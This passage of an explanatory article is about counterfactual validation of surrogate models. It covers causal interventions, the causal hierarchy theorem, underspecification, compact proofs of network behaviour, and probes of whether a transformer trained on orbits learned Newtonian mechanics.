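# Counterfactual validation of surrogate models: testing whether a model has captured a mechanism

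## What a surrogate is and what it means to capture a mechanism

A surrogate model is a model used in place of another system or model, usually because it is easier to run or understand. The system or model it replaces, called its target, may be a natural system such as the atmosphere or a living cell, a computer simulation, or an AI model. An engineer who needs ten thousand runs of a fluid simulation, each taking a day, might run it a few hundred times, fit a fast statistical model to the results, and use that model for the rest. Counterfactual validation means judging a surrogate by whether it responds to changes as its target does. Someone chooses a change, uses the surrogate to predict its effect, and compares the prediction with the change's actual effect on the target.

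Almost any machine-learning model can serve as a surrogate. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists Gaussian process regression (a method that interpolates smoothly between known points), neural networks, and ensembles of decision trees among the usual choices. In *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, Semenova (2025) describes surrogates used in climate science, epidemiology, drug development and groundwater modelling, and complains that each field builds and judges them in its own way. Semenova proposes a common framework with an evaluation checklist that covers predictive accuracy, similarity between the surrogate's spread of outputs and the true one, and usefulness in the task at hand. The checklist does not include a test of what happens when somebody interferes with the target.

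That omission matters because a surrogate can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons until conditions change. To explain what "the wrong reasons" are, we need to say what a mechanism is.

### Mechanisms and interventions

Barometer readings fall before storms because low atmospheric pressure both lowers the reading and brings the storm. A model that predicts storms from barometer readings may therefore do well. But if someone sets the needle high or low by coin toss, this doesn't affect the weather, and the model can no longer predict storms.

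The philosopher Jim Woodward builds an account of mechanism on this difference. In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) defines an intervention on a variable X as a change in X that alters some other variable Y, if at all, only through X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the intervention alone must fix the value of X, and it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a pill breaks this second condition if the act of swallowing it makes them feel better and the drug does nothing. The intervention also must not be caused by anything that influences Y independently, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y. An intervention need not be a human action. The moon's gravity causes the tides because the tides would differ if something altered the moon's pull, whether or not anyone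 could alter it.

On Woodward's view, a relationship is causal if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions, though not necessarily all. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit. So a surrogate can capture a mechanism over one range of conditions but not another, and any claim that it has captured the mechanism should state the range.

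A mechanism has parts, and Woodward requires that one could in principle change the behaviour of one part without changing the rules that govern the others. His worked case is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls it down, friction holds it back, and its acceleration is

a = g sin φ − μ g cos φ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ the angle of the slope and μ the coefficient of friction between the two surfaces. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.3 and g = 9.8 metres per second squared, the gravity term is 4.9, the friction term is about 2.5, and the block accelerates at about 2.4. Now grease the slope so that μ drops to 0.1. The gravity term is still 4.9, the friction term shrinks to about 0.8, and the acceleration rises to about 4.1. A curve fitted to slides on the dry slope could match the formula at every angle, but it would have no term for the grease to change.

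Woodward also gives an example from biology in which two mechanisms fit the same ordinary observations. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes only when lactose is present. In the biologists Jacob and Monod's model, a regulatory gene produces a protein, the repressor, that blocks the genes for those enzymes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. Alternatively, lactose could switch the enzyme genes on directly. Observing normal bacteria with and without lactose can't distinguish the two accounts, but they differ on what happens in a mutant whose regulatory gene produces no repressor. If Jacob and Monod are right, the mutant should make the enzymes all the time, and if lactose acts directly, it should make them only when lactose is present. Such mutants make the enzymes at full level with or without lactose, as Jacob and Monod's model predicts.

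Critics object that this account of causation is circular, since intervening on something means causing it to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal, but denies that it is viciously circular. We can know that a coin toss set the barometer needle, and that the coin has no other path to the weather, without already knowing whether the needle affects the weather. That reply seems good enough for testing a surrogate, but the tester still has to show, on separate grounds, that the intervention could affect the outcome only through the variable it changed.

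### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a variable to a value, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the difference with the equation Y = 3X + U, where U stands for everything unmeasured about the case and varies randomly with mean 0 and variance 1. If X is set to 1, an interventional prediction can give only a distribution of Y values centered on 3.

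Suppose, though, that we have already observed a case with X = 2 and Y = 6.5, and want to know what Y would have been in that case if X had been 1. We first use the observation to recover the background, U = 6.5 − 6 = 0.5. We then change X to 1 and recompute Y with the same background, which gives exactly 3.5. The observation lets us work out U for this case, which an intervention on a new case would not.

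When the target is a patient, nobody can check a counterfactual value like the 3.5. A doctor who gave treatment A cannot go back and give treatment B to the same person in the same state, and giving B afterwards is a different test because A may have changed the patient's condition. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that some writers regard counterfactuals as unscientific for this reason. In practice, researchers treat one group, leave a similar group untreated and compare the averages, which tests an interventional claim. Most tests called "counterfactual" are of this kind.

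Simulators and computer models are the exception. An experimenter can save a program's complete state, including its random numbers, and restart it from there with one thing changed. The second run shows what the program would have done in that same case. If the program is a weather simulator, the run doesn't establish what the real storm would have done, because the storm can't be rerun.

### The proposal to validate surrogates of AI models

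Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from learning machines*, want scientists to apply this kind of standard to surrogates of AI models. Neural networks often predict well in fields where nobody understands why they do. They propose using such a network to derive a simpler model, "a model of a model", that a scientist can take apart and reason with. They would validate this simpler model with "scientific counterfactual methods", and not only with a theorem about it or a good score on training and test data, because two models can give the same response through different mechanisms.

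They use the word "counterfactual" broadly, to cover statistical hypothesis tests and controlled experiments as well as reasoning about particular cases. All of these concern data that nobody has collected. For such data, the group distinguishes generalization from extrapolation. A model generalizes if it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. Developers check this with a held-out test, training the model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. A model extrapolates if it does well under conditions unlike those it was trained on.

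Their historical illustration is astronomy. Ptolemy and Copernicus modelled the motions of the planets with epicycles, which are circles moving on other circles. These models predicted well in their day, but when new observations disagreed with them, astronomers added more epicycles. Newton's mechanics made few assumptions and remained accurate far beyond the observations that had suggested it. Its failures were useful too, because Uranus's departure from its predicted path led astronomers to Neptune, and a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit later became evidence for general relativity. The example is good evidence that extrapolation is a mark of having found a mechanism. It is weaker as a model for testing, because nobody has intervened on a planet and because Mercury shows that Newton's laws also have a limited range.

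Surrogates have a precedent in chemistry. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac remarked that the laws governing all of chemistry were known, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. Chemists responded with approximate theories, now called model chemistries, that are consistent with quantum mechanics without being derived from it, and they came to trust these theories because they stood up to experiment. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues admit that AI reverses the situation, since chemists had the understanding but could not do the computation, whereas an AI model is easy to compute but hard to understand. This seems to be a bigger problem than they allow, because a chemist could check an approximation against known laws, while someone extracting a surrogate from a network trained on gene data has no such laws to check it against.

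To say where in an AI model one should look for a mechanism, the group splits the model in two. A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output y, and they write it as

y = f(x), with f = h ∘ g.

The function g turns the input into an internal representation, and the decision function h turns that representation into an answer. In an ordinary neural network, g might be every layer except the last, and h the last layer. In a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, g is roughly the step that sorts an input down through the trees, and h is the step that combines their outputs.

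Their best illustration of what g could deliver is a gas. In this example, a model receives only the paths of an enormous number of particles, with nothing labelled "pressure" or "temperature". If g reduced the paths to those quantities, and h related them by the gas law PV = nRT, a scientist could learn the law from the model. The scientist could also use the model to answer interventional questions, such as what happens to the pressure if the temperature rises while the volume stays fixed.

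Trained models rarely divide so neatly into parts. The split between g and h is not unique, and it can even be drawn so that g does nothing and h does all the computation. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that the parts of a neural network do not in general represent parts of the world. They cite a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. They add that changing such units generally does not change the prediction in the way the unit's label would suggest. In Woodward's terms, the obvious pieces of the network, such as its units, are not the parts of the mechanism.

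Scale is also a problem. Researchers have linked nearly 4% of human genes to cancer, but only a handful matter in any one patient. Thousands of simple, correct accounts of individual tumours may therefore not add up to a simple account of cancer. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues suspect that large neural networks pose an even harder problem, with simple local pieces that interact in complicated ways. In 2021 they judged that, a few special cases aside, methods for extracting surrogates from such models did not exist, and they listed experimental design among the work to be done. Their research programme does not specify which interventions to make or how close an agreement to require.

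### The area of a rectangle

The group illustrates the standard with a toy example in which a random forest learns to predict the area of a rectangle from the lengths of its two sides. Suppose the training rectangles have sides between 1 and 10, so no area is larger than 100. Each tree in the forest divides the space of possible rectangles into boxes, and for any rectangle in a box it predicts the average area of the training rectangles in that box. The forest then averages its trees' predictions.

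With enough examples, the forest will do well on a held-out test of rectangles with sides between 1 and 10. But the trees have no cuts beyond 10, so every tree puts a 20 by 20 rectangle in the same box as a 10 by 10 one. The forest predicts an area a little under 100, while the rule "multiply the sides" gives the true area, 400. The forest can't predict more than 100 for a rectangle of any size, because its predictions are averages of training areas, and none of those is above 100.

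Doubling one side while leaving the other alone shows more about how the two models work.

| Intervention | "Multiply the sides" | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 becomes 8 × 5 | 20 becomes 40 | about 20 becomes about 40 |
| 8 × 5 becomes 16 × 5 | 40 becomes 80 | about 40 becomes about 50 |
| 10 × 10 becomes 20 × 10 | 100 becomes 200 | just under 100, unchanged |

Under the multiplication rule, doubling a side always doubles the area, but in the forest the same intervention can double the predicted area, raise it by a quarter or leave it unchanged, depending on the starting rectangle. The forest stores many local averages rather than a single relationship between side length and area that holds everywhere. Those averages happen to follow the multiplication rule wherever there were examples to average.

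The two models agree in the top row of the table, so an intervention within the range of the training data need not reveal a difference between models. It does so only if the training data could not already distinguish them. For example, if every training rectangle were a square, at least three rules would fit perfectly: multiply the sides, square the second side, or average the squares of the two sides. A held-out test on more squares could not tell these rules apart, but doubling the first side of a 5 by 5 square would, because the rules then give 50, 25 and 62.5. All the lengths are still between 1 and 10, within the training range, but the intervention has broken the link between the two sides, much as the coin toss broke the link between the barometer and the air pressure.

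### Fidelity to a model and truth about the world

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues want surrogates that "capture, in detail, the behavior of the AI algorithms" they come from. They also expect a good surrogate to extrapolate far better than the model behind it, and they cite with approval some equations, extracted from a neural network by symbolic regression (an automated search for short formulas), that often did so. The rectangle example shows that a surrogate cannot do both outside the training range. A surrogate that is perfectly faithful to the forest returns a little under 100 for the 20 by 20 rectangle, copying the forest's mistake. The multiplication rule returns the correct area, 400, but this differs from the forest's output by more than 300.

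Which answer is better depends on what the surrogate is for. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* considers people affected by an opaque AI system who need a rough idea of how it works. For them, the surrogate M should match the system itself, including its mistakes, so that M(x) ≈ f(x). A user who wants to know what the forest will do with a large rectangle needs a surrogate that reproduces the forest's errors, whereas a scientist studying rectangles wants the correct geometry. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from drawing scientific inferences with it, and criticize research on interpreting AI models for often conflating the two. They add that even a sound inference from a predictive model reveals only associations in the data, so a scientist interested in causes needs further assumptions.

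The group probably wants the surrogate to keep the multiplication and discard the flat predictions beyond 10 as a quirk of the method. But nothing in the forest shows which to keep. We can tell because we already know about rectangles, and scientists lack that kind of knowledge in the cases that interest them.

Fidelity and truth need separate tests. To check fidelity, we give the forest a 20 by 20 rectangle and compare its output with the surrogate's. Checking truth requires measuring an actual 20 by 20 rectangle and comparing the result with the surrogate's output. The fidelity test is usually easy to run, because an AI model accepts any input we choose, but people may wrongly report it as a test of truth.

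Biologists have long faced this problem, since many of their surrogates are animals or cell cultures standing in for human patients. Baetu (2016), in *The 'Big Picture'*, finds that they accept results from validated surrogates as legitimate evidence about the target, but treat each extrapolation as a partly justified hypothesis that still needs testing. An old objection is that this is circular, because one must study the patient to know that the mouse resembles the patient in the ways that matter, and then the mouse is superfluous. Validation usually avoids this by making a few expensive checks on the target and relying on the surrogate for the rest, but much depends on which checks one makes. Measuring a single 20 by 20 rectangle is enough to reject the forest as an account of area, but not to establish multiplication, because the average of the squared side lengths is also 400.

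## What held-out scores and proofs can establish

If two mechanisms produce exactly the same data, no held-out test can tell them apart, however large. The three area rules that agree on every square were one example, and the problem arises even with two correlated variables.

### Identical data, different interventions

Suppose X and Y each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the first model X causes Y:

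X = U₁, Y = 0.8X + 0.6U₂.

In the second model Y causes X:

Y = U₁, X = 0.8Y + 0.6U₂.

U₁ and U₂ are independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient 0.6 keeps the variance of the second variable at 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Both models produce the same joint distribution of X and Y. Under either one, the best prediction of Y from X is 0.8X, with a mean squared error of 0.36. A surrogate that uses this formula has the best possible held-out score.

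Now someone sets X to 2. In the first model, where X causes Y, Y averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In the second, where Y causes X, the intervention replaces the equation for X and leaves the equation for Y alone, so Y still averages 0. The surrogate predicts 1.6, which is right only in the first model, and a million more observations wouldn't show which model is correct.

A model that is wrong about an intervention can even get the better held-out score. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary drug that doctors give mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure, and they are also the only people the drug helps. Among treated patients 74% survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But if everybody received the drug, 25% would survive, and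 if nobody did, 40% would. On held-out patient records, a surrogate that predicts 74% and 32% has a mean squared error of about 0.21, while one that predicts 25% and 40%, the correct answers about the intervention, has an error of about 0.28. A complete model of the mechanism would get both sets of numbers right, but a simple predictor can get the best score on these records without modelling the mechanism.

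### Identical experiments, different counterfactuals

An experiment on X would show which of the two linear models is right. But some pairs of models predict the same results for every experiment. Let T be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Let U be the result, 0 or 1, of a hidden fair coin toss for each patient. In one model Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In the other Y = T xor U, which is 1 only when T and U differ.

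| Hidden coin | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = T xor U, untreated | Y = T xor U, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both models, half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated ones. A randomized trial of any size would correctly show no average effect. Yet in the xor model, the treatment changes every patient's outcome, curing half of them and harming the other half.

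Suppose a patient received the treatment and did not recover. If Y = U, the coin was 0, and the patient would not have recovered without the treatment either. If Y = T xor U, the coin was 1, and the patient would have recovered without it. Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair to show that two models can give completely different answers about whether a treatment killed someone while predicting the same results for every possible trial. If the target is a program, rerunning it from a saved state with only T changed is enough to distinguish the two models.

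### The causal hierarchy theorem

These pairs are typical. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a system into three layers: what one observes, what happens under interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They represent the system as a structural causal model. It consists of equations that compute each observed variable from other observed variables and unmeasured background factors, and a probability distribution over those background factors. Such a model determines the answers at all three layers.

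A higher layer of the causal hierarchy collapses to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that matches the truth on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If interventions collapsed to observations, for example, a perfect fit to observational data would guarantee correct answers about every intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any layer collapses form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

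The theorem requires only that there are finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. It otherwise allows any model, including models with hidden common causes. The linear pair falls outside these conditions because its variables are continuous, but Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar pair with yes-or-no variables. In one model X influences Z, which influences Y, and in the other Y influences Z, which influences X. If the two links flip the value they pass on with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the models produce identical observational data, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.74 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

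Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions. Given any system with correlated variables, one can write down a rival model in which a single hidden factor sets every variable and none of them affects another. The rival produces the same data, but in it an intervention on one variable never changes the rest. If the variables are independent, one can add a causal dependence that does not change the data. Interventional data do determine counterfactuals in some exceptional cases. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related topological theorem, that causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the result to simplified models, which surrogates usually are. Agreement between a simplified model and a detailed one at a lower layer almost never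 guarantees agreement at a higher layer.

Real mechanisms aren't drawn at random, so a set of measure zero could still contain systems that people care about. Bareinboim and colleagues mention deterministic relationships as a possible exception. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) reports another, where all three layers coincide for language models if one conditions only on the root variable, which nothing else in the model influences.

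A more important qualification is that the theorem treats every conceivable model as a candidate. A researcher who knows that X happened before Y can rule out the model in which Y causes X. With enough knowledge of this kind, which the held-out score can't provide, researchers can sometimes use observational data to determine what an intervention would do.

### Models that tie on held-out data

The theorem leaves open whether rival models occur in practice, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that they do. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out score. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and the models failed in different ways. The usual explanation for failures in the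 field, a difference between the training data and the world, does not account for this variation, because it implies that models trained in the same way should fail in the same way.

Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic. If I is the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the whole population, then

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data reveal only that difference. Suppose it is 0.1 per day. Then β = 1.1 with D = 1 fits the early data as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20. In the first case the epidemic peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and in the second with about 30%. The two versions also disagree about interventions that one could try early on. A 10% cut in transmission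 would make the first epidemic shrink, since 0.99 − 1 is negative, but would reduce the growth rate of the second only from 0.1 to 0.085.

The group then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

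Medical models had the same problem. Ten models for detecting eye disease again differed only in their random starting point. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The group also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, each using different gene variants to represent clusters of closely correlated ones. The predictors' scores on held-out British patients were only weakly related to their scores on non-British patients (rank correlation 0.135).

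These models are now out of date, and newer ones may vary less on the same tests. But the experiments still show that models with similar held-out scores can differ in ways that matter in use. Most of the tests changed the models' inputs rather than intervening on the system that produced the data, so they are weaker evidence about mechanisms than the epidemic example. Disagreement among the copies proves that at least one is wrong, but agreement would prove much less, since all 50 could have learned the same shortcut.

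### What a proof guarantees

Unlike a held-out score, which measures performance on a sample of inputs, a proof can cover every input in a range. A typical theorem about a model f has the form "for every input x in the set R, the output f(x) has property P". Somebody has to write down both R and P, which is called the specification. In most work on verifying neural networks, R is a small neighbourhood around one input, and P is the property that the model's answer stays the same throughout R. Such a proof shows that small disturbances to the input can't change the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

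The specification can come from another program. If the target is a simulator, its code defines its output for each input, so one could in principle prove that the surrogate stays within some error of the simulator over a range of settings. Nobody has such a definition for a storm or a cell. Engineers can prove that a weather model conserves mass, but only observations can show that the real atmosphere follows the rest of the model's equations. Likewise, a sound proof that the random forest never predicts an area above 100 would not stop the forest from being wrong about large rectangles.

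Even when a specification exists, a proof that a model meets it may tell us nothing about how the model works. If there are few enough inputs, we can prove the model's accuracy by running it on all of them and counting the correct answers, without examining its internals.

### Compact proofs as evidence of mechanism

Shorter proofs are more informative. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were trained with different random seeds and averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

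The researchers then worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer's attention step determines how much weight each input gets. In these networks, a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The network then copies whichever number has most of the weight. This account, "attend to the largest and copy it", is itself a surrogate for the network.

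To test the account, the group turned it into 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy. Where the account leaves part of the network unexplained, the proof assigns that part the value that would reduce accuracy most, so the bound is valid even if the account is false. A poor account leaves more of the network to these worst-case values, which makes the bound weaker. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

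| Proof | What it uses about the network | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | It splits into separate paths, and the order of the numbers barely matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | Also, attention grows with the size of the number, and some parts barely vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without the trick for parts that barely vary | Attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 34.9% |

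The names "cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the amount of computation grows with the range of numbers the network can take as input. The cubic proof uses some facts about the network's structure, and it needs about four million times less computation than brute force while giving a bound less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows are perhaps better evidence, because using one more correct fact about the network doubles the accuracy that Gross and colleagues can prove with about the same amount of computation.

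They also looked at proofs that simplify the attention step to a single pattern, in which only the size of the number matters. The bound tended to be tighter for networks that this simplification described more accurately. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the simplification's accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right for one task and one small architecture.

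A short proof with a tight bound is therefore good evidence that an account describes what the network does, at least over the inputs the proof covers. Such a proof also resembles an intervention test, because it bounds what would happen if the unexplained parts took any of their possible values. A loose bound is much weaker evidence that an account is wrong, because the method may just be too pessimistic. A network may contain many small irregularities that cancel out in practice, but a proof that leaves out how they combine must allow for all of them adding to the error. In one case this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee was useless.

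*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together, and cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). As networks grow, it becomes harder to keep worst-case errors from accumulating. The method also needs a precise definition of success, which was easy to give here because the task, finding the largest of four numbers, has an unambiguous answer.

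### How many interventions a test needs

Mathematics can also help with natural systems by showing how many experiments are enough. A system with 20 yes-or-no variables allows about 3.5 billion different interventions, because an experimenter can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. Testing a surrogate on every one of them would be infeasible.

Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, proved that far fewer are enough if one knows the causal graph, the diagram of which variables directly influence which. In their example, an engineer designs a circuit in a simulator, builds it, and wants to know whether the real circuit behaves as the simulator predicts. The engineer can hold some voltages fixed or cut wires, and the circuit layout gives the graph.

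Two models are ε-close if, after every possible intervention, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε. One test distinguishes a system that matches the proposed model exactly from one that is not ε-close to it. For n variables, the test requires on the order of log n interventions, with roughly n/ε² measurements after each. It gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time, and taking the majority verdict over repeated runs makes errors rarer. With 100 variables and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 10,000 measurements per intervention, before constants and logarithmic factors.

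A few interventions can be enough because each can set many variables at once and so test many local mechanisms. Acharya and colleagues also proved an inequality that limits how much two whole models can differ when all their local parts are close, so small local errors cannot add up to a large difference that the test would miss.

Their test requires discrete variables, a graph without loops, and an experimenter who can set any chosen group of observed variables. It also limits how many direct causes a variable has and how many variables are linked by hidden common causes, because the number of interventions can grow exponentially with both. These assumptions suit a circuit better than a cell or a climate. They proved that for the related task of comparing two unknown systems, some graphs require many interventions even if the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier results.

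The most demanding assumption is that the graph is known. In the linear pair at the start of this section, the only question was whether the arrow runs from X to Y or from Y to X, and a tester who knew the graph would already have the answer. The group also has a version for comparing two unknown systems with an unknown common graph, such as the gene networks of people with and without migraine. That version still requires the two systems' arrows to fit together in one diagram without a loop, which rules out opposite arrows between X and Y.

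Experimenters often cannot set the variable of interest but can set others. *CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) works out what such substitute experiments can contribute. Each experiment may rule out some of the models that fit the observations, because the remaining models must also match its results. With unlimited data, the range of possible answers therefore shrinks or stays the same. Sometimes it shrinks to a single answer, but in other cases several remain no matter how often one repeats the experiment.

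### Good decisions under many changes

A different theorem shows what success under intervention implies about the mechanism. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The result also applies to surrogates, because a prediction counts as a decision scored by its accuracy. The environment then changes through interventions on its variables, and the agent is told what changed but is not retrained. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score.

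They prove that if the agent's regret is zero after every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the score. If its regret is at most δ, the decisions determine an approximate causal model whose error shrinks in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, they prove that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

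The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose an agent must choose between treatment A, which works only if the patient has a certain condition, and treatment B, which works only if the patient does not. We want to know p, the probability that a patient has the condition when someone sets X to 1. With probability q, an experimenter sets X to 1, and otherwise removes the condition directly. We tell the agent q and nothing else about the patient. The chance that the patient has the condition is then q × p, and a perfect agent should choose A once this exceeds one-half. If the agent switches from B to A at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An imperfect agent whose chance of success is always within 0.05 of the best possible could switch at the same point with p anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. We could repeat this with X set to 0 to find out whether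 X affects the condition.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller responds in a fixed way to the system's state, although it is famous for supposedly showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Their own theorem comes much closer to this popular reading, but it also has strong assumptions.

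The strongest assumption in Richens and Everitt's theorem is that the agent does well after all interventions of the relevant kind, on every environment variable and in every random mixture. No finite number of tests can confirm this, and anyone who could calculate the best decision after each intervention would already have the causal model. The theorem therefore does not offer an easier alternative to counterfactual validation, but it does show that no surrogate can pass the full range of such tests by relying on correlations alone. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller range of changes will reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much.

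Telling the agent about each change is less of a problem, because an agent that copes without being told could ignore the information. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments. For example, if X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and the score depends only on Y's average, the best decision never reveals X's influence. The original proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, which leaves out most control problems. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

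In the theorem, an agent "has learned" a causal model if someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The network need not contain parts that correspond to the parts of the mechanism, and a giant table of correct decisions would also satisfy the theorem. The reconstructed model can be used to predict the effects of interventions but not to answer counterfactual questions, so Y = U and Y = T xor U would still look the same.

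Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the environment with a variety of goals in a fixed one. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment and pursues goals made of up to n steps. It achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. From its choices between pairs of goals, they reconstruct the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

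√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 steps gives an error of at most 0.1. The bound tightens as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. An agent that is good only at single-step goals need not encode any such model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know little about rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound for the same 51-step goals is about 2 percentage points, so the reconstructed model could treat the event as impossible.

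## Tests on systems whose law is known

To test whether a kind of model can capture a mechanism, researchers often generate data from a known law, train a model on the data, and check whether the model has learned the law. Because they know the law, they can work out the right answer to any question about the system, including questions about situations absent from the data. They can also generate as much data as they want, so a failure is unlikely to come from a shortage of examples.

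It is hard to decide what counts as having learned the law. Some researchers look at how a model adapts to new tasks, while others search its internal activity for quantities such as force or try to turn parts of the model into formulas. Planetary orbits have become a common test case, and these methods have led to different conclusions about whether models have learned the law that governs them.

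### A transformer that predicts orbits

Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, and Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the rest. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, the unit that a language model predicts. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

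The transformer is an excellent surrogate for these solar systems by the standard of a held-out test. Its R², the share of the variation in the true positions that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999 on held-out solar systems. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts no movement when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

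### The inductive bias probe

Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so every learning method must favour some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion depends only on its state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities involved). Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on the state. In their test, the inductive bias probe, they train the model on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend on the state, then examine its predictions for other inputs.

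The probe is easiest to follow on a line with three positions. A counter starts at position 1, and the moves R, L and S shift it right, shift it left or leave it where it is. The sequences R and RRL both take the counter to position 2, and RR takes it to position 3. The tester tosses a coin for each position to label it 0 or 1. The tester then fine-tunes the model, meaning that it gets a little further training, on some labelled sequences and asks it to label others. For the next round, the tester goes back to the original model and tosses the coins again. Four rounds might give these predictions:

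| Round | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is how often the model gives the same label to sequences that end in the same position. R and RRL get the same label in three of the four rounds, so R-IB is 0.75. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is how often the model gives different labels to sequences that end in different positions. The label for RR differs from those for R and RRL in three of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375.

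A model that relied on position alone would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because two coin tosses match half the time. A model that always answered 1 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so the tester needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues report both measures rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

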